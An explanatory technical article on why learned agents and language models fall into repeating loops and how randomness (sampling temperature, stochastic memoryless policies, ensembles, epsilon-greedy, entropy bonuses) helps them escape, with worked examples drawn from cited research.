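# Repeating loops in learned agents and the use of randomness to escape them

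## What a repeating loop is and why determinism produces one

A degenerate loop is a cycle of repeated text or actions that makes no progress toward an agent's task and does not end by itself in useful time. Agents that learn from data or from trial and error fall into such loops in many settings. For example, a game player may walk back and forth between two squares, or a chatbot may repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit. The oldest remedy is randomness. An agent that sometimes departs from its highest-rated action may escape the loop, but nobody can predict its behaviour exactly.

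A joint test of AI agents by government AI institutes from Singapore, the United Kingdom and several other countries produced clear examples of repeating loops. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes language models (programs that write text one fragment at a time) working on cybersecurity puzzles with a command line and other tools. In one transcript, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into its terminal three turns in a row. In another, the agent wrote on turn 71 that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, and it called the tool for giving up. It repeated the same words and the same call on turn 72, apparently because the first call to give up got no response either.

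### Agents, states and policies

The vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. In the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an agent that, on each step, receives some indication of its environment's current state and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the change. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent. When the observation leaves out some of the state, which is called partial observability, different situations can look the same to the agent, and this is itself a cause of loops.

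A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Learning of Dynamical Systems in Uncertain Environment* (2019) gives the two standard forms. A deterministic policy is a function π: S → A from states to actions, so the same state always yields the same action. A stochastic policy assigns a probability π(s, a) to each action a in state s. The probabilities in each state sum to one, and the agent draws its action from that distribution.

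A language model's observation is its context, the text it conditions on, which includes its own earlier output and the results of its actions. Its elementary action is to write the next token, a word or piece of a word.

### The finite-state argument

The joint state s(t) consists of the environment's state and the agent's memory at step t. If the environment and the agent's policy are both deterministic, the next joint state is a function of the current one, s(t+1) = F(s(t)).

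Suppose also that the task allows only N unfinished joint states. If the agent is still working after N steps, the list s(0), s(1), …, s(N) has N + 1 entries but only N possible values, so s(i) = s(j) for some i < j ≤ N. Applying F repeatedly to both sides gives s(i+k) = s(j+k) for every k ≥ 0, so from step i onward the agent repeats the same j − i steps forever. A deterministic run that has not finished within N steps therefore never will.

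Take a robot on a grid of six cells with a goal in the bottom right corner. Its policy assigns one move to each cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | cell 1: move right | cell 2: move down | cell 3: move left |
| **Bottom row** | cell 4: move up | cell 5: move left | cell 6: goal |

Starting from cell 3, the robot visits 2, 5, 4 and 1, and its fifth move takes it back to cell 2. There are five unfinished cells, so the proof allows the first repetition no later than this. The robot then keeps circling through 2, 5, 4 and 1, passing beside the goal on every lap. One bad entry, in cell 5, causes the loop. If that entry were "move right", the robot would finish in three moves.

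*Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (2022) uses the term path-cycle for this shape, a path whose last state leads back to an earlier state on it. If every step has a cost, the total cost of following a path-cycle grows without bound. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (2012), which treats planning problems with fixed action results and incomplete observation, therefore assigns infinite cost to a policy that ends up in one.

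The proof requires both the agent and the environment to be deterministic. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate their model with a short exchange in which the agent takes action 2 in state 65 and lands in state 15, then takes action 1 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again but lands in state 44 this time, because the environment is random. In a deterministic environment, an agent that always chose these actions in these states would alternate between states 65 and 15 forever.

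The conclusion still holds if the agent has a finite memory. A counter with ten values, for example, multiplies the number of joint states by at most ten, so N is larger but still finite. N is unbounded only if memory can grow without limit, and a language model's context comes close to that.

### How a language model picks a token

A model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

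pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The number T is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. As T approaches zero the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, and this limit is greedy decoding, which always writes the token the model holds most probable. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 the formula gives:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
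|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Many systems also cut off the improbable end of the distribution before they sample. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. In the exact rule that Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, use, a token survives if the tokens more probable than it add up to less than p. Set p to 0.8 in the example. At temperature 1 the first two tokens survive and share the probability 73 to 27. At temperature 0.5 the first token alone exceeds 80%, so it is the only survivor, and the model writes it with certainty even though the temperature is not zero. (This assumes that the program applies the temperature before the truncation.)

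### Why the proof does not settle the matter for language models

Greedy decoding makes a language model deterministic, but the finite-state argument does not explain the model's loops. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats text generation as a process whose state is the entire context. Every new token lengthens the context, so the process never returns to an earlier state, and any statement about a loop concerns only the most recent tokens. When a model has just written the same sentence for the second time, its context is longer than it was after the first, so it could continue differently without contradicting the finite-state argument.

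Real models do have a maximum context length, so the argument still holds in principle. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) consider a model that drops its oldest token once the window is full. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K, the model has a finite number of possible states, about Vᴷ, so under greedy decoding it must eventually cycle. But for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), they estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible one-token transitions. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) counts only plausible text, which reduces the number of states to roughly V·bᴷ⁻¹, where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next. Even with b as low as 2, a window of 2,048 tokens gives more than 10⁶⁰⁰ states.

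No run of any model gets near such a bound, and actual loops start much sooner. When Farid had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue a prompt for 576 tokens at temperature 0.3, it settled into a 19-token loop.

Determinism also doesn't explain why some models loop more than others. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran several models on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. Under greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. Decoding was deterministic for both, so the difference must come from what the two models learned.

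### Useful cycles

In a task without an end, the finite-state argument applies to good policies as well as bad ones, so repetition is not in itself a fault. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that every fixed deterministic policy in a finite deterministic environment eventually enters a cycle, and the best policy is one whose cycle has the highest average reward. A walking robot, for example, moves forward by repeating the same leg movements with every stride.

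Joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so a walking robot has infinitely many possible states and may never return to exactly the same one. In continuous control, the counterpart of a repeating loop is a limit cycle, a closed orbit in the space of states that nearby trajectories approach over time. Limit cycles can be a sign of competence. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that trained policies that carry an internal memory from step to step frequently settle into stable closed orbits as part of near-optimal behaviour.

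Other periodic orbits are failures. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) studied controllers for a pendulum and proved, with computer assistance, that some simple formula-based controllers have periodic orbits that stay a fixed distance away from the target position. A pendulum that starts near such an orbit stays near it and keeps accumulating penalties. Controllers are usually judged by their average score over many test runs, which can hide this problem.

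Polling a server is harder to classify. An agent that checks every minute whether a job has finished sends the same request and reads the same answer many times. Because the job is advancing, the underlying state changes even though the observation repeats. If the server has crashed, the same behaviour is a degenerate loop, and the agent may be unable to tell the difference. This is one reason engineers limit loops instead of trying to forbid them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that every tool-using agent runs in a loop of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result, and that the issue is whether an effective bound covers that loop. The bound is usually in the harness, the program around a language model that runs its tool calls, keeps its history and determines when to stop.

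### Repeated words, repeated reasoning, repeated actions

Degenerate loops take different forms. Pipis and colleagues describe a greedy run of OpenThinker3-1.5B on a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeated its reasoning, re-deriving several times that each word is a sorted pair without getting any further. Later in the same response, it began repeating a statement such as "the word is the pair sorted" verbatim and never stopped. On another problem, about numbers divisible by 22, the model did move forward, but it made the same error several times, each time reaching a contradiction and starting again.

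Repeated actions are the form that matters most for agents. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), language models operated a mechanical puzzle box with movable joints, and a model might try joints A, B and C and later go back to the same sequence. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a step loop as a run of consecutive steps that repeats the same action or the same intent without advancing the task, so an agent that rewords its search query each time can still be in a loop. An agent can also loop without getting an error message, as in a case where all 254 repeated database calls succeeded (armincat, 2026, *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*).

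The joint government test suggests that these forms can occur separately in practice. Seah and colleagues counted a repeated action whenever an agent called the same tool with identical arguments on three or more consecutive turns. They counted stagnant reasoning when two consecutive pieces of reasoning overlapped by more than 75%. One of the two models repeated actions in 28.9% of its runs and showed stagnant reasoning in 55.3%, so a check that looks only at tool calls would miss much of its stagnant reasoning. The other model repeated actions in 12.4% of its runs and showed stagnant reasoning in 3.6%.

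### What a small chance of escape is worth

Return to the robot on the grid and make its policy stochastic in one place: in cell 5 it moves right, to the goal, with probability e and left otherwise. Let E be the expected number of passes through cell 5. The first pass is certain. With probability 1 − e the robot comes round again and faces exactly the same prospects, so

E = 1 + (1 − e)E, which gives E = 1/e.

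If the robot turns right with probability e = 0.5, it gets out after two passes on average. With e = 0.01, it needs an average of 100 passes, or 399 moves counted from cell 3. With e = 0, the robot is deterministic and never gets out. The elementary argument for randomness is that even a 1% chance of turning right is enough for the robot to escape eventually.

The robot may take too long to escape, even if it eventually would. The probability that it is still circling after m passes is (1 − e)ᵐ. For e = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 passes and 5% after 300. With a budget of only 20 passes, the robot escapes 18% of the time.

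In a language model, the escape probability e depends on every token in the loop. Chen and Wang observe that the text is fixed in advance as long as the loop continues, so the probability Q of one more complete copy is the product of its token probabilities, and e = 1 − Q. If a loop has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 99.95%, Q is about 0.99 and e is about 0.01. For sampling with temperature alone, they show that if Q never exceeds some value q below one, the expected number of further complete copies is at most q/(1 − q). When Q = q, this bound is 1/e − 1, which matches the grid result except that the last, broken pass does not count as a copy. If Q is exactly one, the loop is locked. Greedy decoding can lock a loop, and so can top-p truncation, as the one surviving token in the earlier example suggests. Sampling at a positive temperature without truncation never locks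 a loop, though the escape probability may be too small to matter.

The chance of escaping a loop depends heavily on the temperature. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a sequence of zeros and ones, with a window of three tokens and therefore only 14 possible contexts, and measured how many steps it took for the starting text to stop influencing the output. It took about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, the starting text still influenced the output after a million steps. Larger models also escape loops. Farid sampled GPT-2 at temperature 0.55 and saw it enter two loops, stay in each for more than a hundred tokens, and leave both.

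The formula 1/e applies when the chance of escape is the same on every pass, as it is on the grid. In a language model, each copy goes into the context and tends to make another copy more likely, so an estimate from the first few passes will usually be too optimistic.

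## Agents without memory: why the best fixed policy is sometimes random

The robot that circled on the grid could escape its loop without randomness if one entry in its table were corrected. No random policy can do better than the corrected one.

In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent always sees the state, then some deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy, including policies that use randomness or remember the past. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) proves this classical result geometrically, but a shorter argument shows why it holds. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its current policy afterwards. If the policy chooses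 action a in s with probability π(s, a), its expected total reward from s is the average Σₐ π(s, a)·Q(s, a), which cannot exceed the largest Q(s, a). Always taking the action with the largest Q therefore does not reduce the expected reward from s. It does not reduce the expected reward from other states either, because the choice in s only affects what happens after the agent reaches s. Making this change in every state gives a deterministic policy that does at least as well as the original.

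The argument holds only if the agent knows which state it is in. If two states look alike, a memoryless policy must use the same action probabilities in both, so a change that helps in one can hurt in the other.

### Two states that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes an example with two states, which look the same to the agent, and two actions, A and B. In one state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped.

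An agent that can see the state earns R on every step. A memoryless deterministic agent can only play A forever or B forever. Either way, it earns R at most once, then gets stuck in the state where that action is wrong and loses R on every step. This is a degenerate loop of length one. An agent that chooses A or B with equal probability on each step averages zero reward.

The table gives the totals for R = 1 when each reward counts for 10% less than one received a step earlier:

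| Agent | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
| Alternates A and B, unlucky start | −1, 1, 1, … | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 on average | 0 |
| Repeats one action, lucky start | 1, −1, −1, … | −8 |

All of these totals grow in proportion to R, so Singh and colleagues conclude that a random memoryless policy can beat the best deterministic one by any margin, and that an agent that sees the full state can beat the random policy by any margin. The alternating agent does almost as well as the one that sees the full state, but it needs memory to keep track of time or its last action.

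Kaelbling and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which an agent leaves an office to find a printer and will probably end up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. Every deterministic memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average. It makes the same move in both halls, so in one of them the agent never reaches the printer, and that possibility makes the average infinite however quickly the agent gets there from the other. The best random policy goes east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and west otherwise.

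### A corridor with one reversed cell

The same number appears in a standard textbook example that is easy to solve by hand. Three cells and a goal lie in a row. The agent starts in cell 1 and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. In cells 1 and 3, "right" moves it right and "left" moves it left, except that a wall blocks "left" in cell 1. In cell 2 the actions are switched. All three cells look the same to the agent, so a memoryless policy is just the probability p of choosing "right".

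Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the expected number of steps to the goal from each cell. Then

n₁ = 1 + p·n₂ + (1 − p)·n₁

n₂ = 1 + p·n₁ + (1 − p)·n₃

n₃ = 1 + (1 − p)·n₂

The first equation gives n₁ = n₂ + 1/p. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives n₂ = (3 − p)/(p(1 − p)), and so

n₁ = (4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)).

The policy's value is −n₁. Setting its derivative to zero gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2.

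| Probability of "right" | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | never arrives |
| 0.05 | 82.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.586 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 44.2 |
| 1 | never arrives |

At p = 1 the agent moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, and at p = 0 it keeps pushing against the wall. The rows for 0.05 and 0.95 correspond to an agent that normally takes its favourite action but chooses by coin toss 10% of the time. This agent eventually gets out, but it takes four to seven times as long as the best policy.

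If the agent chooses an action more often to get through cell 2, it also chooses that action more often in cells 1 and 3, where it is a mistake. The corridor, unlike the grid, therefore has no single bad entry to correct, and the best memoryless policy is partly random even when the agent has nothing left to learn about the corridor. The exact amount of randomness hardly matters near the optimum, since a fair coin takes only a third of a step more on average.

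### How much randomness an agent needs

Montúfar and co-authors derived upper limits on how much randomness the best memoryless policy needs. In one of their examples, a maze with 13 cells, the agent senses only its immediate surroundings and can move north, east, south or west. Three of the cells send it back to the start, and one of them, cell 13, also gives a reward. Cells 3 and 9 look the same to the agent. Montúfar and co-authors point out that an agent that always makes the same move in both will go round the maze without reaching cell 13, so it should choose between east and west at random.

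Their 2015 bound depends on the number of observations that fit more than one state, |U|, and the number of actions, |A|. Some optimal memoryless policy needs at most |U|·(|A| − 1) non-zero probabilities beyond the one per observation that every deterministic policy has. The maze has four actions and 10 possible observations, two of them ambiguous, so the bound allows 2 × 3 = 6 extra non-zero probabilities. At most 16 of the 40 probabilities in the policy table therefore have to be non-zero. The bound was also useful in practice. In the team's maze experiments, agents using a restricted family of policies with 23 adjustable parameters learned better than agents using larger families with 29 and 30, while families with 2 and 11 were too limited to do well.

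*Geometry of Policy Improvement* (Montúfar and Rauh, 2017) tightened the bound. If at most k states fit an observation, the agent never needs to randomise among more than k actions there. With 50 actions and two possible states, two actions are enough. The proof extends the argument about averages. For each of the k states, the expected Q of a random choice is a linear function of the action probabilities. A new set of probabilities does no harm if its expected Q is at least as high as the old one's in all k states, which gives k linear inequalities. Some set of probabilities satisfying them all has at most k non-zero entries. For k = 1, this gives the classical theorem that a single action is enough.

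An agent sometimes needs to randomize over the full k actions. In one example, a task has n states that all look alike and n actions. The action with the same number as the state gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random state. Every other action gives a reward of −1 and leaves the state unchanged. Montúfar and colleagues note that the best memoryless policy here chooses uniformly among all n actions. An agent that always repeats one action gets stuck as soon as it lands in a state with a different number.

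Ambiguity does not always call for randomness, however. In another of their examples, two states look alike. The right action brings a large reward, the wrong one brings a large penalty, and a third brings a moderate penalty but leads to a state where every action is well rewarded. If the penalty for the wrong action is large enough, the best memoryless policy is a cautious, deterministic one that always takes the third action, even though an agent that could see the state would never choose it.

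Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time. Kaelbling and colleagues take the irrational probability in the printer example as a hint that the problem is hard. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a learner that improves its policy in small steps can also stop at a policy that is not the best but that no small change improves, according to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021). A trained agent may therefore have too much or too little randomness even when its designers allowed for the right amount.

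### What a little memory is worth

Memory usually works better than randomness. In the corridor, an agent that starts with "right" and then alternates reaches the goal in three steps, as fast as an agent that can see its exact position. This takes only one bit of memory, to record the last action. The best memoryless policy takes 11.7 steps on average.

An agent without memory can also do better by keeping track of time. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, study deterministic policies that depend on the current observation and the time, and that repeat after a fixed number of steps. In their example, an agent moves along an endless row of states, several of which share each observation. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, and the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the beginning. The best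 fixed deterministic policy scores 4.02, a policy with a period of 3 scores 7.48, and one with a period of 9 scores 9.61, compared with 10 for an agent that remembers everything. A longer period doesn't always score higher, and a period of 4 scores only 6.18. But doubling or tripling a period can never lower the best achievable score, because the longer cycle can always repeat the shorter one.

Clocks work well in these examples because the agent knows where it starts and its actions have fixed results. If the corridor agent started in an unknown cell, or if its wheels sometimes slipped, it could no longer work out where it was by counting steps. It would have to estimate its position from its past observations and actions. Kaelbling and colleagues regard this kind of memory as the only truly effective approach across a wide range of environments.

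Singh and colleagues object that methods for estimating the hidden state rest on strong assumptions, such as how many states there are, and can need a lot of data and computation. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, give the resource demands of memory-based methods as a reason to study random memoryless policies. According to Müller and Montúfar, no algorithm can find the best policy with unlimited memory for every task that runs forever. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memory is often unnecessary because memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks.

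Müller and Montúfar observe that a policy with finite memory is equivalent to a memoryless policy in a larger task whose state includes the contents of the memory. The results on memoryless agents therefore also apply to agents with finite memory. An agent whose memory is too small to tell its situations apart can still loop, and can still benefit from randomness.

### Unfamiliar situations as hidden states

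In all of these examples, the agent's sensors miss some relevant information, but many agents that loop see everything relevant, such as the robot on the grid and the pendulum controllers with proven periodic orbits. The classical theorem shows that an optimal deterministic policy exists for such agents, though they have to learn it from limited experience and may not succeed.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that limited experience itself makes a task partially observable. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. During training it can learn to read every training map without error, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer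 than 95% correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. The observation is complete, since the map shows where the otters are, but the robot is uncertain how to read it.

Ghosh and colleagues formalize this by assigning a probability to every environment consistent with the agent's training data. Each test run takes place entirely in one of these environments, drawn at random according to those probabilities, and the agent isn't told which. They call this an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part of the state reflects the agent's limited knowledge of the world rather than the limits of its sensors. If the probabilities are right, the agent's expected score in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected score in new situations. Because the task is partially observable, the best policy will generally use memory, and the best memoryless policy will generally be random.

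Their first experiment produced the simplest kind of loop. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to guess which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the run. A wrong guess costs one point, and the agent sees the same picture again, for at most 20 guesses. The team trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on 10,000 pictures. A DQN estimates Q with a neural network and takes the action with the highest estimate. To rule out poor exploration as an explanation, they gave the agent the result of every possible guess for every training picture in advance.

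On new pictures, the trained DQN agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Its policy was deterministic, so it made the same guess each time it saw the same picture. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake, and with one that worked through the categories from most to least probable without repeating any. All three did equally well on the training pictures, where the first guess was right, but the DQN agent did worse than both of the others on new ones. Much of the difference comes from the rules of the game, under which the DQN agent loses 20 points on a picture it misjudges, while an agent that never repeats a guess loses at most 9.

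The result applies beyond DQN. Any method that treats the training pictures as a fully observed task will search for a deterministic policy, because such a task has a deterministic optimum. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in, say, 99% of the environments an agent might face and still do worse than random choice overall, if its mistakes in the remaining 1% are severe enough, as an endless loop can be.

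### Guessing with and without memory

We can compare how well each strategy performs in a smaller version of the guessing game with three labels. For a given picture, the labels are correct with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent knows these probabilities but not which label is correct.

If it always guesses the most probable label, it is right immediately in 60% of cases and never right in the other 40%.

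A memoryless random agent guesses label i with some fixed probability qᵢ. When i is the correct label, the agent needs 1/qᵢ guesses on average, so over all cases it needs

Σᵢ pᵢ/qᵢ

guesses, where pᵢ is the probability that i is correct. An obvious choice is to guess each label as often as it is correct, qᵢ = pᵢ. Every term of the sum is then 1, and the agent needs three guesses on average. This is no better than ignoring the probabilities and picking uniformly, which also takes three. Matching the probabilities saves time on the likely labels but wastes it on the unlikely one, which takes ten guesses when it happens to be correct.

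The best choice lies in between. Minimising the sum while keeping the total of the qᵢ at 1 requires pᵢ/qᵢ² to be the same for every label, so qᵢ must be proportional to √pᵢ. Ghosh and colleagues derive this square-root rule for the case in which every wrong guess counts equally, however late it comes. Randomness helps only if the agent can guess again. If only the first guess counts, the best policy is to pick the most probable label every time, as in ordinary classification.

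| Strategy | Guessing probabilities | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label every time | 1, 0, 0 | infinite (fails in 40% of cases) |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 |
| In proportion to pᵢ | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 3 |
| In proportion to √pᵢ | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 2.7 |
| Elimination, with memory | each label once, likeliest first | 1.5 |

The square-root rule is the same as softmax sampling from the agent's beliefs at temperature 2, because halving the logarithm of a probability gives the logarithm of its square root. A memoryless agent should therefore act as if it were less sure than it is.

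Elimination takes an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 guesses and uses no randomness. Randomizing with the square-root rule instead of guessing greedily reduces the average from infinity to 2.7. Memory then removes most of the remaining wasted guesses, which repeat labels the agent has already tried.

### Randomness in the wrong places

Adding the same amount of randomness in every state, as exploration noise with a constant rate does, can help an agent in unfamiliar situations. The corridor agent, for example, got out by tossing a coin 10% of the time. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that randomness that ignores what the agent is unsure about can fail almost as badly as acting completely at random.

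Their proof uses a tree of junctions with n levels. At each junction the agent goes left or right, and it can see where it is. The goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. If it reaches the bottom row anywhere other than the goal, it goes back to the top and starts again.

A deterministic agent takes the same path every time, so at best it finds the goal in one of the two possible worlds and loops forever in the other. The best memoryless agent tosses a coin at the top of the tree to choose left or right, then deterministically keeps going that way. It reaches the goal on half of its passes, so it needs two passes on average, no matter how deep the tree is.

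If the agent has at least a 10% chance of a wrong turn at every junction, its chance of success per pass is at most ½ × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, because it must make n − 1 correct turns in a row after the coin toss at the top. At exactly 10%, it needs about 15 passes on average in a tree with 20 levels and about 350 with 50 levels. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every junction needs around a million passes with 20 levels. As the tree gets deeper, the 10% agent's chance of success per pass exceeds the fair-coin agent's by an amount that becomes negligible compared with the best memoryless policy's chance.

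The agent is unsure only about which side the goal is on, so a random choice helps only at the top junction and undoes progress everywhere else. Ghosh and colleagues draw the same lesson for a maze agent, which might act deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and randomly where it is less confident. However, they also show that in some tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal, a standard method that rewards randomness during training gives exactly the best memoryless policy, but only for one pattern of uncertainty.

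### Letting disagreement set the amount of randomness

A designer needs a measure of the agent's uncertainty to put randomness where the agent is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues get one by training several policies, each on a different sample of the same training levels, a method they call LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). Each policy is penalized for differing from a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

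Suppose there are two members and two actions. In a familiar situation, both members give "left" a probability of 0.9, and so does the combined policy. In an unfamiliar one, the first member gives 0.9 to "left" and the second gives 0.9 to "right". The highest probability for each action is then 0.9, which rescales to 0.5. The combined policy is therefore nearly deterministic unless its members disagree, in which case it chooses at random.

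The team tested LEEP with four members on Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then played new ones. The comparison was with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning method that already draws its actions at random and that the team ran with a bonus for randomness. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, gives the scores on new levels after 25 million training steps, together with those of a PPO agent with memory:

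| Game | PPO | PPO with memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 5.25 ± 0.5 | 6.53 ± 0.12 |
| Heist | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 3.73 ± 0.45 |
| Bigfish | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 2.74 ± 1.1 | 4.16 ± 0.42 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 ± 0.33 | 1.57 ± 0.3 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

LEEP was clearly better in Maze and probably in Heist. In the other two games, the differences were well within the margins. The 2021 paper counts Dodgeball among LEEP's clear successes based on its training curves, so the advantage there may have appeared later in training. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below a random policy's, which did not happen with LEEP.

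These scores don't establish that LEEP works by breaking loops, because nobody counted the loops. PPO was random too, so the comparison is between two ways of being random. Part of the gain also came from having several policies. In Maze, an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but fell short of LEEP. Averaging the members' probabilities, instead of taking the highest, also gave a lower score. LEEP scored 5.85 with two members and 6.91 with eight. Ghosh and colleagues call a handful of policies a crude approximation to everything an agent might be unsure about.

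The results for PPO with memory are harder to reconcile with the guessing game, where memory helped more than any amount of randomness. A network summarized everything the agent had done so far in the level for its policy, yet the agent did no better than ordinary PPO in any of the four games. Rahme's explanation is that the agent had nothing to remember in training, because the screen showed all it needed and the network could tell which training level it was in with more than 99% accuracy. To eliminate wrong guesses, an agent has to remember its failures and treat them as evidence, and an agent that hardly ever fails in training has little opportunity to learn this. LEEP's policies get some practice in being unsure, because each has to stay close to others that learned from different levels.

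## Adding noise to actions and observations

Most agents get their randomness from a simpler source than an ensemble of policies. A common one is exploration noise, which makes an agent try actions during training that its policy would not choose. Researchers often leave some of this noise on after training, when it can also break loops. Noise in the agent's observations can have a similar effect.

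### A random action with probability epsilon

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in the form that DQN uses. On each step, the agent takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value:

aₜ = a random action, with probability ε

aₜ = argmaxₐ Q(sₜ, a), with probability 1 − ε

With |A| actions to choose from, each action other than the favourite has probability ε/|A|. Training usually starts with a high ε and lowers it gradually. For the final test, some researchers keep a small ε and others set it to zero.

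*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) gives two reasons for ε-greedy's popularity besides its simplicity. Every sequence of actions has some chance of occurring, so the rule excludes no solution in advance. The random actions also do not depend on what the agent has learned, so poor training does not make the agent explore worse.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that epsilon-greedy policies tend to score higher than greedy ones on Atari video games, even after training. Loops are one plausible reason. Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the documentation for the Atari test suite, lists several games, including Breakout and Tennis, that stay frozen until the player presses the fire button. Until then the screen does not change and the game never ends, so a greedy agent that prefers some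 other action will repeat it forever. Nine of the 18 joystick actions include the fire button. If the agent can use all 18 and ε is 0.05, it presses fire by chance on 2.5% of its decisions. The game then starts after 40 decisions on average, or under three seconds of play at four frames per decision. With a reduced set of four actions, only one of which is fire, it takes 80 decisions on average.

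The same rule works for language-model agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies it after a program has turned the model's text into one of the actions that the task allows:

π^ε(a | h) = (1 − ε)·π(a | h) + ε/|A(h)|

Here h is the history so far and A(h) is the set of allowed actions. The noise replaces whole actions and does not change how the model chooses tokens, so it cannot produce a garbled command.

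Random actions also make an agent's results harder to interpret. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) notes that noise helps planning agents avoid cycles but makes policies harder to compare. Instead, its agents keep a record of the states they have visited and deterministically pick the best action that leads to a new one. If no such action exists, the run fails.

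### Rewarding randomness

Entropy regularisation builds the randomness into the policy itself. The entropy of a policy in a given state, H = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a), is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. During training, the agent receives a bonus proportional to H. For a single decision it maximises

Σₐ π(a)·Q(a) + β·H

and the solution is π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β), the softmax formula with β as the temperature. The two methods spread their randomness very differently. Suppose the agent rates three actions at 1, 0.9 and 0:

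| Method | Rated 1 | Rated 0.9 | Rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% |

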